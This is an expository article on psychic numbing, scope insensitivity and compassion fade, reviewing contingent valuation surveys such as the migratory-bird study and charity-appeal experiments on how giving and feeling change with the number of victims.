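# Psychic numbing, scope insensitivity and how people feel about human extinction

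## What do psychic numbing and scope insensitivity mean?

Psychic numbing is the weakening of feeling towards victims as their number grows. Scope insensitivity is a related pattern in which the value people say they place on an outcome changes little or not at all when the size of the harm or benefit changes greatly. Psychologists and economists have looked for these patterns in responses to charity appeals, medical programmes, oil spills and genocides. Both ideas are also relevant to how people think about human extinction, in which roughly eight billion lives would be at stake.

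Someone who hears that one rescue saved 87 lives and another saved 88 will probably feel no better about the second, and will probably value the two about equally. The psychologist Paul Slovic (2007) used these numbers in *If I look at the mass I will never act* to illustrate how little people may value an additional life when many are already at stake. Overlooking one life in 88 makes little difference, but the same insensitivity matters much more at the scale of nuclear war. On that subject, Slovic quotes the biochemist Albert Szent-Györgyi, who said he would risk his life for one suffering man, but "I am unable to multiply one man's suffering by a hundred million."

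Slovic's example depends on the listener hearing the two numbers on separate occasions, which psychologists call separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, a person judges the options side by side, and presumably almost anyone who saw 87 and 88 together would prefer 88.

### The terms and how they differ

Discussions of numbing often confuse three claims that need different evidence: that people's response flattens as numbers rise, that it falls as numbers rise, and that an identified person moves people more than an unidentified one. Each can be true while the others are false, and the field's terms exist largely to distinguish them.

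Psychophysical numbing means that each further life at stake adds less to the value people put on saving them, though the total still rises. A donor with this pattern would give more to save a thousand people than to save a hundred, but less than ten times as much. In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) offer a variant of the rescue example. In the first case, one woman is in danger of dying and a donation would save her. In the second, 87 others are also in danger, and the donation would still save only her. They expect people to give more in the first case. In Slovic's original pair the number of people saved goes up, but here it stays at one while the number in danger goes up, so the donor saves everyone in the first case and one in 88 in the second. A smaller gift in the second case might therefore reflect proportion dominance, which means judging help by the share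 of those in need who are saved rather than by how many are saved.

Compassion fade, which some writers call the collapse of compassion, is an absolute fall in feeling or helping as the number of victims rises. It is a much stronger claim than psychophysical numbing, because it implies that a larger group in need can receive less in total than a smaller one. Västfjäll and colleagues use the term for a drop in either feeling or donations. They hypothesize that the drop in feeling causes the drop in donations, though one could conceivably happen without the other.

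Scope insensitivity describes how people value a benefit, not how they feel about it. The measure is usually willingness to pay, the most a person says they would pay for a stated benefit. The benefit need not involve human victims, and much of the early argument was about lakes and birds. Scope insensitivity and psychophysical numbing are not sharply distinct, because a curve that flattens early enough is flat for practical purposes.

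The following table shows how the patterns would look in a donor's offers. The amounts are purely illustrative.

| Pattern | To save 1 life | To save 100 lives | To save 10,000 lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal value for every life | $1 | $100 | $10,000 |
| Psychophysical numbing | $1 | $10 | $100 |
| Scope insensitivity | $20 | $20 | $21 |
| Compassion fade | $20 | $12 | $5 |

The identifiable-victim effect has no row because it concerns who the victims are. It is a greater readiness to help a specific, identified victim than unidentified or statistical ones. A donor shows the effect by giving $20 for a girl with a name and a photograph but $10 for a child the appeal doesn't describe. Both appeals are for one child, but in practice comparisons seldom hold the number of victims fixed. Västfjäll and colleagues describe the effect as a preference for one identified individual over numerous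 unidentified victims, which varies both identity and number. If a donor gives more to one named child than to a crowd, the reason may be the name, the number of victims, or both.

The singularity effect is the claim that identifying victims increases help for a single victim but not for a group. On this view, showing people the names and photographs of eight children would do little to increase help for them, because people form a coherent impression of one person more easily than of several at once.

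### Where the ideas came from

The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed survivors of the Hiroshima bombing in the 1960s and called the way some of them closed down emotionally "psychic numbing". He defined it in Michigan Public's *What survivors of trauma have taught this eminent psychiatrist about hope* (2023) as "a diminished capacity or inclination to feel". He also applied the term to the wider public, and said in Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* that people took in the fact that the hydrogen bomb could end the world and then suppressed it.

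Economists came to the subject through oil spills. After the Exxon Valdez spill of March 1989, the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 required the United States government to issue rules for assessing the damage that spills do to natural resources. Some of that damage is easy to price, such as a fishing fleet's lost catch. But people may care that a stretch of coast exists even if they will never visit it, and their loss when it is damaged has no market price. Economists call this a loss of passive-use value. The proposed method for measuring it was contingent valuation, which uses surveys to ask people what they would pay for something not sold in a market.

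Large sums in damages could depend on such surveys, so the method soon had determined opponents. Exxon sponsored a volume of critical research. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which had to write the rules, appointed a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to decide whether the surveys were reliable. *The Contingent Valuation Debate* (Portney, 1994), written by a member of the panel, describes a "spirited (and occasionally mean-spirited) battle" among government agencies, lawyers and academics.

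One of the main criticisms was that people would pay no more for a large benefit than for a small one. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in the *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, treated this as a question of consistency. If people value something and still want more of it, they should usually be willing to pay somewhat more to get more. The panel thought it rational for the extra amount to shrink with each addition. But it found it hard to defend an abrupt drop, in which people pay a substantial sum for the first small benefit and nothing extra for a far larger one. Its most striking example was a survey about migratory birds. The panel listed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult" among the faults that would make a survey's findings unreliable.

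Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, traces the charge of scope insensitivity to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who raised it at a government workshop in 1984 with a survey about Ontario's lakes. Carson, who defends contingent valuation surveys, prefers the term "scope" to "embedding" because critics had used "embedding" for several different things, including the finding that people offer less for a good when it comes later in a list of goods to pay for. Economic theory predicts this finding under common assumptions, because respondents have already committed money to the earlier items and may regard them as partial substitutes.

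The usual scope test is simpler. Researchers take three goods, each containing the next: say all the lakes in a province (A), the lakes in one region (B) and a single lake (C). They ask a separate group of people about each. Theory then requires

WTP(A) ≥ WTP(B) ≥ WTP(C),

where WTP is willingness to pay. The test fixes the direction of the difference and leaves its size open. According to Carson, proposals to test the size as well rest on strong additional assumptions that environmental goods are unlikely to satisfy. This matters for reading the later literature, because a survey may pass an economist's scope test and still show pronounced psychophysical numbing. If people offer $10 for one lake and $12 for a thousand, the direction is right, and whether $12 is enough is a separate argument.

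The critics also explained why answers vary so little with scale, using an idea from the economist James Andreoni. Donors may get a "warm glow", a good feeling from the act of helping that need not depend on how much the help achieves. Andreoni had used this idea to explain why government spending on a cause does not fully displace private gifts to it. Applied to surveys, it suggests that respondents are stating what they would pay to have done something praiseworthy, and that this amount would be much the same for one lake as for all of them.

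In a 2007 paper, Slovic asked why decent people and their governments had repeatedly ignored genocide. He accepted that every case has its own political and military obstacles, but the neglect recurred so regularly, in Rwanda and then in Darfur, that he looked for a cause in human psychology. He found it in affect, the quick feeling that something is good or bad, which can guide a judgment before any calculation. In his model, mental images and attention produce feeling, and feeling motivates people to help. A death toll is hard to picture and does little to hold attention, so it arouses little feeling. Slovic held that information without affect lacks the meaning people need to use it in a decision.

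Slovic borrowed the term "psychic numbing" from Lifton and changed its meaning. He understood Lifton's numbing as useful, because shutting off feeling enabled rescue workers to function after the Hiroshima bombing. Slovic used the term for a numbing that affects people at a safe distance and leads to apathy. He presented his account as incomplete and in need of further testing, particularly on how imagery, affect and sensitivity to numbers are related.

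### Four curves for the value of saving lives

Slovic set out his argument with four graphs that plot the value of saving lives, V(N), against the number of lives saved, N. He offered two as defensible accounts of how people should value lives (normative) and two as accounts of how people do value them (descriptive). Whether any of the four is right remains in dispute.

The first normative curve is a straight line. If every life has equal value, saving N lives is worth N times as much as saving one. Slovic associates this view with deliberate reasoning rather than quick intuition.

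His other normative curve gets steeper as the number of deaths rises, so each additional death counts for more. Very large losses may be disproportionately serious because they threaten the survival of a community as well as the lives of its members. His example is genocide. On this curve, deaths that would wipe out a people count for more than the same number of deaths in a population that will recover. Human extinction would be the extreme case, since no wider society would be left.

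The flattening curve describes how people do value lives, and it represents psychophysical numbing. Slovic derives it from research on perception. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Weber and Gustav Fechner found that the larger a stimulus already is, the more it must increase before a person notices a change. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later fitted such judgments with a power function, in which the strength of a sensation equals the physical magnitude raised to some exponent, typically below one. With an exponent of 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. Kahneman and Amos Tversky built the same diminishing sensitivity into prospect theory, their account of how people choose under uncertainty, and Slovic suggests that it also governs how people value lives.

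A worked case shows how much this compresses large numbers. Let V(N) = N^0.5, the square root of the number of lives. The exponent here is only an illustration, borrowed from the brightness example; it is not an estimate of how anyone values lives. The first life saved is then worth 1, and the 88th adds about 0.05, roughly a nineteenth as much. Saving one million lives is worth 1,000. Saving eight billion, about the whole of humanity, is worth about 89,400. The number of lives has gone up 8,000 times and the value about 89 times:

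V(8,000,000,000) / V(1,000,000) = 8,000^0.5 ≈ 89.

The result depends heavily on the exponent. At 0.8 the value would rise about 1,300-fold, and at 0.3 only about 15-fold. An exponent of one gives the straight line, and an exponent of zero gives complete scope insensitivity, with eight billion lives worth the same as one million.

Slovic did not think the flattening curve could explain the neglect of genocide. On that curve, the first deaths produce a strong response that does not weaken as more people die, but in the historical record he saw something closer to no response at all. He therefore proposed a second descriptive curve, which rises and then falls. Feeling is strongest for a single life, begins to decline at two, and collapses at some higher number that has become, in his words, simply "a statistic". He tentatively suggested that valuation might follow this curve, which depicts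 compassion fade, to the extent that it depends on feeling. Västfjäll and colleagues, including Slovic, later kept both descriptive curves and proposed the falling one as the better description only in some contexts.

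## Do people offer more money to prevent a larger harm?

In most surveys that test this, people offer more money to prevent a larger harm. But their offers often increase much less than the harm does, and economists have argued since the 1980s about whether that discredits the answers. Most of their evidence comes from contingent valuation.

### How a scope test works

In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a problem, a programme that would reduce it, and how each household would pay, for example through taxes or higher prices. They usually remind people that the money would have to come out of their income. In the open-ended format, they then ask each person to name the most they would pay. In the dichotomous-choice format, each person accepts or refuses a single price, and the researchers vary it from person to person to see how quickly acceptance falls as the price rises.

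The format of the question can greatly affect how much people offer. In a survey about oil spills, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked some people whether they would pay a set price and others to name their own amount (*Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*). When the set price was $1,000 a year, 34 percent agreed to it, but only 3 percent of those who named their own amount offered at least that much.

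The usual scope test is an external test, in which separate groups value different amounts of a good and nothing else differs. In an internal test, each person values several amounts. Carson reports that people almost always pass internal tests. Critics reply that this proves little, since someone who has just offered $20 for a small benefit can see that they should offer more for a larger one.

Carson's counterexample is a survey about Mono Lake in California. People valued a first rise in the water level highly and a second rise even more, but a third much less. The third rise would have toppled many of the lake's well-known tufa towers (limestone columns) and displaced some species, and respondents evidently took these effects into account. Even so, the dispute came to centre on external tests, in which each respondent sees only one version of the question.

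### Three numbers of birds

Desvousges and colleagues conducted the survey on migratory birds that had impressed the NOAA panel. It concerned waste-oil ponds in the south-western United States, where migrating waterfowl landed and died. The researchers proposed a regulation requiring owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, at a cost that oil companies would pass on to consumers. One group of respondents read that about 2,000 birds had died in the ponds in 1989, another read 20,000, and another 200,000. Each version also gave the deaths as a share of the 8.5 million waterfowl on that migration route. Respondents then stated the most their household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" to prevent that number of deaths.

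In May and June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers at two malls in the Atlanta area, which lies outside the birds' route, and 1,205 people completed the questionnaire. The researchers discarded 29 percent of the answers. Most of these came from people who gave no figure, or who offered nothing because they in effect rejected the exercise, for example by saying that the oil companies should pay. The discarded answers also included a few very large offers. The remaining 855 answers were as follows.

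| Bird deaths prevented each year | Share of birds on the route, as worded | Answers | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The offers varied far more within each group than between groups. Desvousges and colleagues applied a Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which compares whole distributions and is little affected by a few huge offers, and found no significant difference between any two groups (p-values from 0.145 to 0.457). They also estimated means using regression models that accounted for respondents' characteristics. The better-fitting model gave means of $59, $59 and $71, which did not differ significantly. An alternative model gave $81, $80 and $123, and the mean for the largest programme was significantly higher only at the 10 percent level.

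The researchers calculated that groups at least twice as large would have made the difference between $59 and $71 statistically significant. The survey would then have passed the scope test, although people offered only a fifth more money for a hundred times as many birds.

In their oil-spill survey, people offered an average of $144 a year to limit the damage from small spills but only $95 to limit the damage from all spills, small ones included. Carson points out that the programme would prevent 90 percent of the damage from small spills but only 75 percent from large ones, so the larger programme may have looked less effective.

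### Wilderness, rescue equipment and drinking water

Peter Diamond, Jerry Hausman and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay to protect wilderness areas of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 million acres from logging. They found no significant difference between the offers (p = 0.42). Carson objects that their test treated the areas as three unordered categories, ignoring their relative sizes. When he and Nicholas Flores related the same offers to acreage, they found that offers rose significantly with size (p = 0.01). In the original study, people also offered an average of $28.54 to protect the largest of the three areas and $78.90, nearly three times as much, to protect all 57 wilderness areas, which together cover about ten times as much land.

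David Schkade and John Payne asked 87 people to think aloud as they answered the bird questionnaire. They too reported that the number of birds had no significant effect on offers. Carson reanalysed their data using the logarithm of each offer, which reduces the influence of a few very large offers, and found that offers rose significantly with the number of birds. His equation implies that an offer roughly doubles when the number of birds increases from 2,000 to 200,000.

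The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch studied embedding in a short telephone survey. They defined three goods, each meant to contain the next: environmental services, better preparation for disasters, and rescue equipment and personnel. One group valued all three in that order, another started with disaster preparation, and another valued rescue equipment alone. The mean offers were:

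| Good | Group valuing all three | Group valuing two | Group valuing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 | – | – |
| Disaster preparation | $29.06 | $151.60 | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 | $74.65 | $122.64 |

Most of the attention went to the bottom row, where rescue equipment was worth $122.64 on its own and $14.12 at the end of a list. Economic theory predicts this effect of order, however, and a scope test compares only what each group offered for the first good it valued. Those offers were $136, $152 and $123. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, report that Kahneman and Knetsch found no significant difference between the means and concluded that people were insensitive to how much the good included.

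Carson replies that people who heard only the phrase "environmental services" had little reason to think it included disaster preparation. The offers for the two narrower goods do differ in the expected direction. The survey is weak evidence for either side, because each group had only 66 to 78 people and the mean offers were far above the medians of $25 to $50.

There is also reason to doubt Kahneman's famous earlier claim that people would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in those of one small region. Carson read the amounts off the published graph and found that people offered about 50 percent more for the whole province. Neither of the papers that make the claim includes a statistical test of it.

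Small risks of death may be harder for people to value than lakes or birds, and surveys about them have had mixed results. Mitchell and Carson (1986) studied trihalomethanes, chemicals that form when chlorine disinfects drinking water and that carry a very small risk of death. They began with interviews and focus groups in southern Illinois, because people seldom think in such small probabilities. Carson lists their survey among those in which people offered significantly more for a larger reduction in risk. He also cites work on food safety, including a short telephone survey, in which offers did not seem to depend on the size of the risk.

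Carson and Mitchell (2000), in *Public Preferences Toward Environmental Risks*, used the drinking-water answers to estimate the value of a statistical life. This is the total a population would pay for small reductions in risk that together should prevent one death:

value of a statistical life = WTP / reduction in each person's risk of death.

Suppose a person would pay $10 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, which implies a value of $1 million per life. If the same person would pay only $12 to remove a risk of 10 in 100,000, the implied value drops to $120,000. So when offers rise more slowly than the risk, the implied value of a life depends on the size of the risk researchers ask about. Carson and Mitchell's own values were lower than most others, which they thought reasonable if people discount a danger that takes many years to cause harm.

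### The case for the surveys

Exxon paid for the bird, oil-spill, wilderness and think-aloud studies. Together with Kahneman's work, they provided most of the early evidence against contingent valuation. Exxon hired William Desvousges and colleagues after the Exxon Valdez spill, when it expected to face a damage claim based on a contingent valuation survey. Kevin Boyle, a member of the team, later wrote that Exxon had not pressured them over what to study. Desvousges recalled that they wrote their proposal in response to a list of research ideas from Exxon, and he thanked the company's staff for guidance on all aspects of the work. He also wrote that he had expected the bird survey to pass.

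Carson had an interest on the other side, since he co-wrote the study of the spill's damage for the State of Alaska. Boyle had first worked for the government's lawyers, who released him in exchange for an economist on Exxon's side. The funding is a reason to examine the study designs closely, but Carson was able to reanalyse Exxon's data, and he still counted the bird survey as evidence of scope insensitivity.

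Carson's main reply was that the critics had overlooked most of the evidence. He listed more than 30 studies from 1984 onwards in which separate groups offered significantly different sums for different amounts of a good. In 19 of them, much of the value was passive-use value, the kind critics thought most suspect. Their subjects included old-growth forests, sea turtles, acid rain and marine debris on distant beaches. He used a lenient threshold for significance, p < 0.10, but many of the results were far stronger. Two of the listed studies were his reanalyses of Exxon's wilderness and think-aloud data.

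Carson attributed the difference to study design. The studies that passed had generally gone through more development work, used larger samples and relied on better survey methods than telephoning people or approaching them in shopping malls. Two large surveys that used face-to-face interviews and extensive visual aids gave some of the clearest results (p < 0.001). One compared two descriptions of what development might do to Australia's Kakadu Conservation Zone. He thought respondents need to understand what they are valuing, believe that the programme could deliver it, and consider their answers carefully.

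A study of information on toxic chemicals in fish gives this argument some direct support. In Douglas Krieger's pilot survey, respondents valued a complete information programme no more than a partial one. After he rewrote the questionnaire to make it easier to understand, respondents valued the complete programme more. A sceptic could answer that a test is easier to pass if the survey is revised until it passes.

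Heberlein and colleagues found the evidence less reassuring. They counted 22 studies of scope in Carson's review, of which four failed outright and two gave mixed results. They compared this to a theory of gravity under which one rock in five "landed on the ceiling rather than the floor".

Economists can estimate the value of some goods, such as outdoor recreation, from what people spend on travel or housing. Carson and his colleagues also collected 616 comparisons between such estimates and contingent valuation survey estimates of roughly the same good, and found correlations of 0.83 to 0.98. These surveys must therefore be about as sensitive to scope as behaviour is. Economists can't make this comparison for passive-use value, because it doesn't affect what people spend.

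### How much more is enough?

Even in data that Carson used for the defence, offers rise far more slowly than the amount of the good. The table below gives exponents for three comparisons, using the power function introduced earlier. An exponent of one means that offers rise in proportion to the amount of the good. The exponents are rough because each is based on only two points.

| Comparison | Increase in the good | Increase in the offer | Exponent |
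|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping-mall survey (means) | 100 times | 1.1 times | 0.02 |
| Birds, think-aloud survey (medians) | 100 times | 2 times | 0.15 |
| Wilderness, one area and all 57 (means) | about 10 times | 2.8 times | 0.44 |

The NOAA panel had objected to "inadequate" responsiveness without saying how much would be adequate. The meaning of "adequate" was still in dispute in 2012, when Desvousges, Kristy Mathews and Kenneth Train published the article *Adequate responsiveness to scope in contingent valuation*.

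Diamond had earlier proposed to test the size of the difference as well as its direction, with the bird survey as an example. A short derivation shows how much depends on the assumptions that Carson doubts. Suppose that people care only about how many birds are alive, and let V(B) be the value in dollars of a population of B birds. Covering the ponds raises the population from B − n to B, so

WTP(n) = V(B) − V(B − n).

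If each additional bird is worth less than the one before, the last 2,000 birds, which bring the population up to B, are the least valuable. Each of the other 198,000 birds in the largest programme is worth at least as much. The offer for 200,000 birds should therefore be at least 100 times the offer for 2,000. Someone who would pay $25 for the small programme should pay at least $2,500 for the large one, if income did not matter. On these assumptions, diminishing value makes the flat answers harder to excuse.

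Diamond's argument is weakest in assuming that only the number of living birds matters. Other economists showed that his version implies people are indifferent between saving birds from oil and adding the same number to the population. Many people would reject that trade. They may object to an industry leaving open ponds of oil in the path of migrating birds, and the netting ends that practice regardless of the number of birds given in the survey. Diamond also assumed that the value a person places on birds doesn't depend on how much money they have, and his condition need not hold under other common assumptions. So theory doesn't give an exact figure for how much more people should pay. Still, it seems hard to find plausible preferences about bird deaths on which preventing a hundred times as many is worth only $8 more.

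### Why offers change so little

Kahneman and Knetsch favoured the warm-glow explanation and described respondents as buying moral satisfaction. In its strict form, this explanation implies that people would offer much the same amount for every good cause, but their offers vary too widely for that. Carson cites average offers of less than $1 for ten clearer winter days at the Grand Canyon, $275 for much cleaner water nationwide and almost $700 for large improvements in several national environmental programmes. It is also unclear how much warm glow people get from paying higher prices, the method of payment in the bird survey. Many economists add that the motive is irrelevant so long as people really would pay. A weaker version of the warm-glow explanation fits the bird data better. People may decide what a cause of that kind deserves and then adjust only slightly for its size.

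Limited budgets explain little of this insensitivity when half the respondents offer $25 or less, because a household that can afford $25 to save 2,000 birds can usually afford $30 to save 200,000. Income also had no significant effect on offers in the better-fitting model of the bird data. Budgets matter more when people must pay for several goods in turn, as in Kahneman and Knetsch's list.

Disbelief is a good explanation for some failures to offer more money for a larger benefit. In a survey by Richard Ready, people offered less to preserve all of Kentucky's horse farms than to preserve 75 percent of them, and he thought they had found the complete plan implausible. In other cases, people don't believe that two programmes would have different effects. If buying a habitat would protect five endangered species, they may doubt that the same purchase could protect only two. Neither explanation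 fits the bird survey well, because the same netting would cover the same ponds in every version.

In focus groups, Desvousges and colleagues found that many people were estimating what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them. They added a sentence to discourage this. Anyone who still estimated the cost would have given the same answer in all three versions, since netting the ponds costs the same however many birds die.

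The percentages may also have hidden the differences between versions. The number of birds rises a hundredfold, but the wording changes only from "much less than 1 percent" to "about 2 percent". Someone who noticed only the percentages would have seen three small problems. Proportion dominance also predicts similar offers across the versions, because in each one the netting would save all the birds that were dying in the ponds. Offers rose more steeply in the wilderness study, which didn't use such wording.

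In a foreword to the 2010 edition of the bird study, Boyle blamed the external test. Shoppers can normally compare alternatives, but each of his respondents saw only one number and had nothing to judge it against. If he is right, people may value larger benefits more but have no way to express that in a single answer. Carson's internal tests are consistent with this explanation, although they can't show whether people hold the larger value beforehand or form it once they see the comparison.

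Heberlein and colleagues looked for an explanation in people's attitudes. They surveyed property owners in northern Wisconsin about the water quality of a well-known chain of lakes and of more than 2,300 lakes in the surrounding counties, and also about wolves, biodiversity and spearfishing. For each subject, they measured how much people knew about the part and the whole, how often they thought about them, how they rated them and what they would pay. They reasoned that someone may know and care about the local lakes but have little feeling for the rest. Such a person might offer more for the part than for the whole, and would then fail the scope test despite understanding the question.

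## Do compassion and giving fall as the number of victims rises?

Several experiments have found that people feel less compassion and give less when an appeal shows more victims, a pattern called compassion fade, but the largest experiments have mostly found no decline. A clean test of compassion fade changes only the number of victims. For example, researchers show some people an appeal for one child with a name and a photograph, and others an appeal for two or eight children described in the same way, then compare the responses. Many experiments also change how fully the appeal identifies the victims, or what share of them a donation would help.

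### One child, two children or eight

Västfjäll and colleagues suspected that compassion and giving start to fall with the second victim. They showed 208 Swedish undergraduates an appeal for a hungry seven-year-old girl called Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both. The students said how much they would give, up to 70 Swedish crowns. In a second experiment, 168 students who had just earned 70 crowns for completing a survey could put some of it in an envelope for Save the Children.

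A third experiment showed each of 107 students groups of one, two and eight children, in separate blocks of eight appeals. The students received 70 crowns at the start of each block, and later gave away what they had offered in one randomly chosen appeal. A fourth, with 131 students, added appeals in which the children belonged to one family. The mean donations were:

| Experiment | Donations | One child | Two children | Eight children |
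|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Hypothetical | 37.7 | 26.3 | – |
| Second | Real | 24.5 | 21.5 | – |
| Third | Real | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Fourth, unrelated children | Hypothetical | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Fourth, one family | Hypothetical | – | 32.9 | 32.1 |

Donations fell every time the number of unrelated children rose, but they fell much less when the money was real. Adding a second child reduced hypothetical donations by 30 percent in the first experiment and real donations by 12 percent in the second. Västfjäll and colleagues gave no standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply differences of about 0.86 and 0.26 standard deviations. The result for real donations (t = 1.67) is significant on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction, but not on the usual two-tailed test (p ≈ 0.10).

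The third experiment is firmer evidence (p < 0.001) because it compared donations made by the same student. Its result is also surprising, since people almost always pass internal scope tests in contingent valuation surveys. These students saw every group size and still gave 14 percent less to eight children than to one. Seeing the sizes in separate blocks may have discouraged them from comparing them.

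Positive feelings fell too. In the first two experiments, students rated how they felt about donating, from slightly negative (−1) to positive (5). The average fell from 3.7 for one child to 3.3 for two in the first experiment, and from 3.5 to 3.0 in the second. In the third, electrodes recorded activity in the cheek muscle used in smiling and in a muscle linked to negative feeling. Activity in the smiling muscle dropped from 0.41 for one child to 0.12 for two and 0.09 for eight, in standardised units. Activity in the other muscle showed no significant trend, though it was highest for eight children.

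Västfjäll and colleagues treat compassion as a mainly positive feeling that draws people towards helping, so they read these results as a loss of compassion. But a rating of how good it feels to donate may not measure sympathy for a child, and they accept that the smiling could reflect the anticipated warm glow of helping. In the second experiment, the students also rated their feelings after they had donated, so some may have felt better because they had given more.

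Donations did not fall when the researchers showed the children in a single photograph and described them as a family. Students gave an average of 32.1 crowns to eight children presented this way, compared with 20.0 crowns when the eight were not presented as a family. But 32.1 crowns was also almost exactly what students gave to a single child, so they still gave no more to eight children than to one. Västfjäll and colleagues concluded that people respond to a family much as they respond to one person. Each group had only about 26 students, so all of these averages are uncertain.

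In a further experiment, about deaths instead of donations, the researchers asked 559 students at the University of Oregon to imagine that a derailed train was leaking toxic chemicals and to choose between two plans. Under the first, either 40 or 60 people would die, with equal probability. Under the second, either no one or 150 people would die, also with equal probability. About half chose the second plan. When its better outcome was changed from no deaths to the death of one named engineer, only 34 percent chose it. The share was 33 percent with two named engineers and 40 percent with three.

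Only the rise from 33 to 40 percent resembles compassion fade, and it was not statistically significant. The larger change, from about half to 34 percent, has a simpler explanation. Many students said they were attracted by the chance that no one would die, and adding the first engineer removed that chance.

### Storks, polar bears and pandas

Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013), in *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, looked for the same pattern in how people respond to animals. In their cleanest test, they paid 171 people on an American university campus $5 for a short task and gave them a letter asking for donations to panda conservation. The letter described one, two or eight pandas, with names, ages and photographs, but the total sum needed was always the same. The researchers stepped away while people put their donations in an envelope, and afterwards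 asked whether they considered themselves environmentalists.

Across the whole sample, the number of pandas had no significant effect. The two kinds of donor differed, however:

| Mean donation | One panda | Two pandas | Eight pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-environmentalists | $3.50 | $2.83 | $2.25 |
| Environmentalists | $2.50 | $3.30 | $2.93 |

Non-environmentalists donated significantly less as the number of pandas rose (p = 0.02), with a correlation of −0.25. Environmentalists' donations did not differ significantly.

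Markowitz and colleagues found a similar split in two other experiments, both with hypothetical donations. In one, 181 students considered helping 450 wood storks after a hurricane. Non-environmentalists offered $14.46 when the whole population was 1,100 storks but $9.49 when it was 25,000, while environmentalists offered $18.08 and $19.00. The number of birds helped stayed the same, so this experiment tested proportion dominance. In the other, 212 students imagined finding $10 and meeting someone who was collecting for polar bears. Non-environmentalists offered $6.21 for one named bear and $4.64 for the world's polar bears, while environmentalists offered $6.73 and $6.97. These two appeals differed in the number of bears and also in that one identified a single bear by name.

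One explanation is that people already committed to a cause treat any appeal as a reminder of the wider problem, whereas others rely on how the appeal makes them feel. If so, compassion fade would mostly affect people a campaign has not yet won over. The consistency across three quite different appeals gives this explanation some support.

But one of the panda results fits it poorly. Non-environmentalists gave a dollar more to the single panda than environmentalists did, which is odd if environmentalists care more about animals. The average cell of that table had fewer than 30 people, so chance could account for much of the difference. Markowitz and colleagues also point out that they asked about environmentalism last, so the appeal may have affected the answers. Someone who had just kept most of the $5 might have hesitated to call themselves an environmentalist.

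### Experiments with larger samples

Political communication researchers found nearly the opposite of compassion fade. Shanto Iyengar reported that Americans supported welfare programmes more after seeing statistics about poverty than after seeing a story about one poor person. P. Sol Hart found that readers supported climate policies more after a news story about many polar bears than after one about a single bear. Perhaps describing one victim raises more donations but less support for government action than describing many.

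*The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) measured feelings, donations, willingness to volunteer and support for policies in the same experiments. The first experiment had 924 American participants, not counting those who failed attention checks. Participants read an appeal for one named single mother in poverty, five named mothers, "millions of single mothers", or the millions together with one named mother. Half the appeals concerned the United States and half Kenya. Participants then said how much of a $50 prize they would donate if they won it.

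The number of mothers made no significant difference to feelings (p = 0.23), donations (p = 0.41) or any other measure. But people reported stronger feelings, more willingness to volunteer and much more support for government help when the mothers were American. So most of the measures could detect a difference between appeals, although donations did not vary significantly by country either.

The second experiment, with 1,085 Americans, used the story of Rokia from earlier research on identified victims. Hart and colleagues thought some of that research had compared a moving story and a photograph with a dry list of facts, so they used the same text for both versions, except that one replaced Rokia's name with "girls across the East African country of Kenya". Each text appeared with a photograph of a child, a map or no image. Again they found no significant difference on any measure (p =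 0.96 for donations).

Hart and colleagues suggested several reasons why they might have missed a real effect. Their participants were giving away a prize they might never win, rather than money they already had. The mothers in the first experiment were poor but not starving, and since they had children, even the single mother was not a lone victim. In the second experiment, naming one country may have led people to see the girls as a unit, much as the family appeals did in the work of Västfjäll and colleagues. If that last explanation is right, the theory could still be true but would be less important, because most charity appeals name a country.

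They also considered sample size. Each experiment had an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 or more, but a meta-analysis had estimated the identifiable-victim effect at only 0.05. In the second experiment, the mean donation was $7.89, and the means for one girl and for many differed by a few cents. The published figures imply a rough 95 percent margin of error of $1.60 on that difference, or about a fifth of the mean donation. A fall of 30 percent, like the one in Västfjäll and colleagues' hypothetical donations, is therefore unlikely, but a fall of 12 percent, like the one in their real donations, remains possible. A small rise is also possible, but a rise of more than about a fifth is unlikely, even though the appeal went from one girl to girls across a whole country.

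Västfjäll and Slovic also helped produce a result in the opposite direction. They worked with Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues on *Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited* (2022), which repeated a 2011 experiment in which 120 people had read about one or eight children from Darfur. In the original, people felt less compassion for eight children than for one, but only if they expected to be asked for money. The original researchers concluded that people suppress feelings that might be costly.

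The replication used the same materials with 1,177 American participants. People reported more compassion for eight children than for one, whether or not the researchers told them to expect a request. The difference was modest, at about 0.28 standard deviations, but highly statistically significant. Hypothetical donations out of $25 did not differ significantly (p = 0.07). People's mood worsened more after seeing eight children than after seeing one.

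These results may be compatible with the Swedish ones. Hagman and colleagues asked, among other things, how sympathetic and compassionate people felt towards the children, while the Swedish students rated how they felt about donating. People may feel more sympathy for eight suffering children than for one and still find a small donation to the eight less satisfying.

In *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving*, Moche, Karlsson and Västfjäll (2024) asked 1,979 Americans to imagine an email from a kindergarten that wanted to buy Christmas gifts for 20 or 200 children from poor families. The study put no upper limit on donations. About half the participants simply said what they would give, which averaged $39 for 20 children and $75 for 200. Whether the appeal pictured one child or five made almost no difference.

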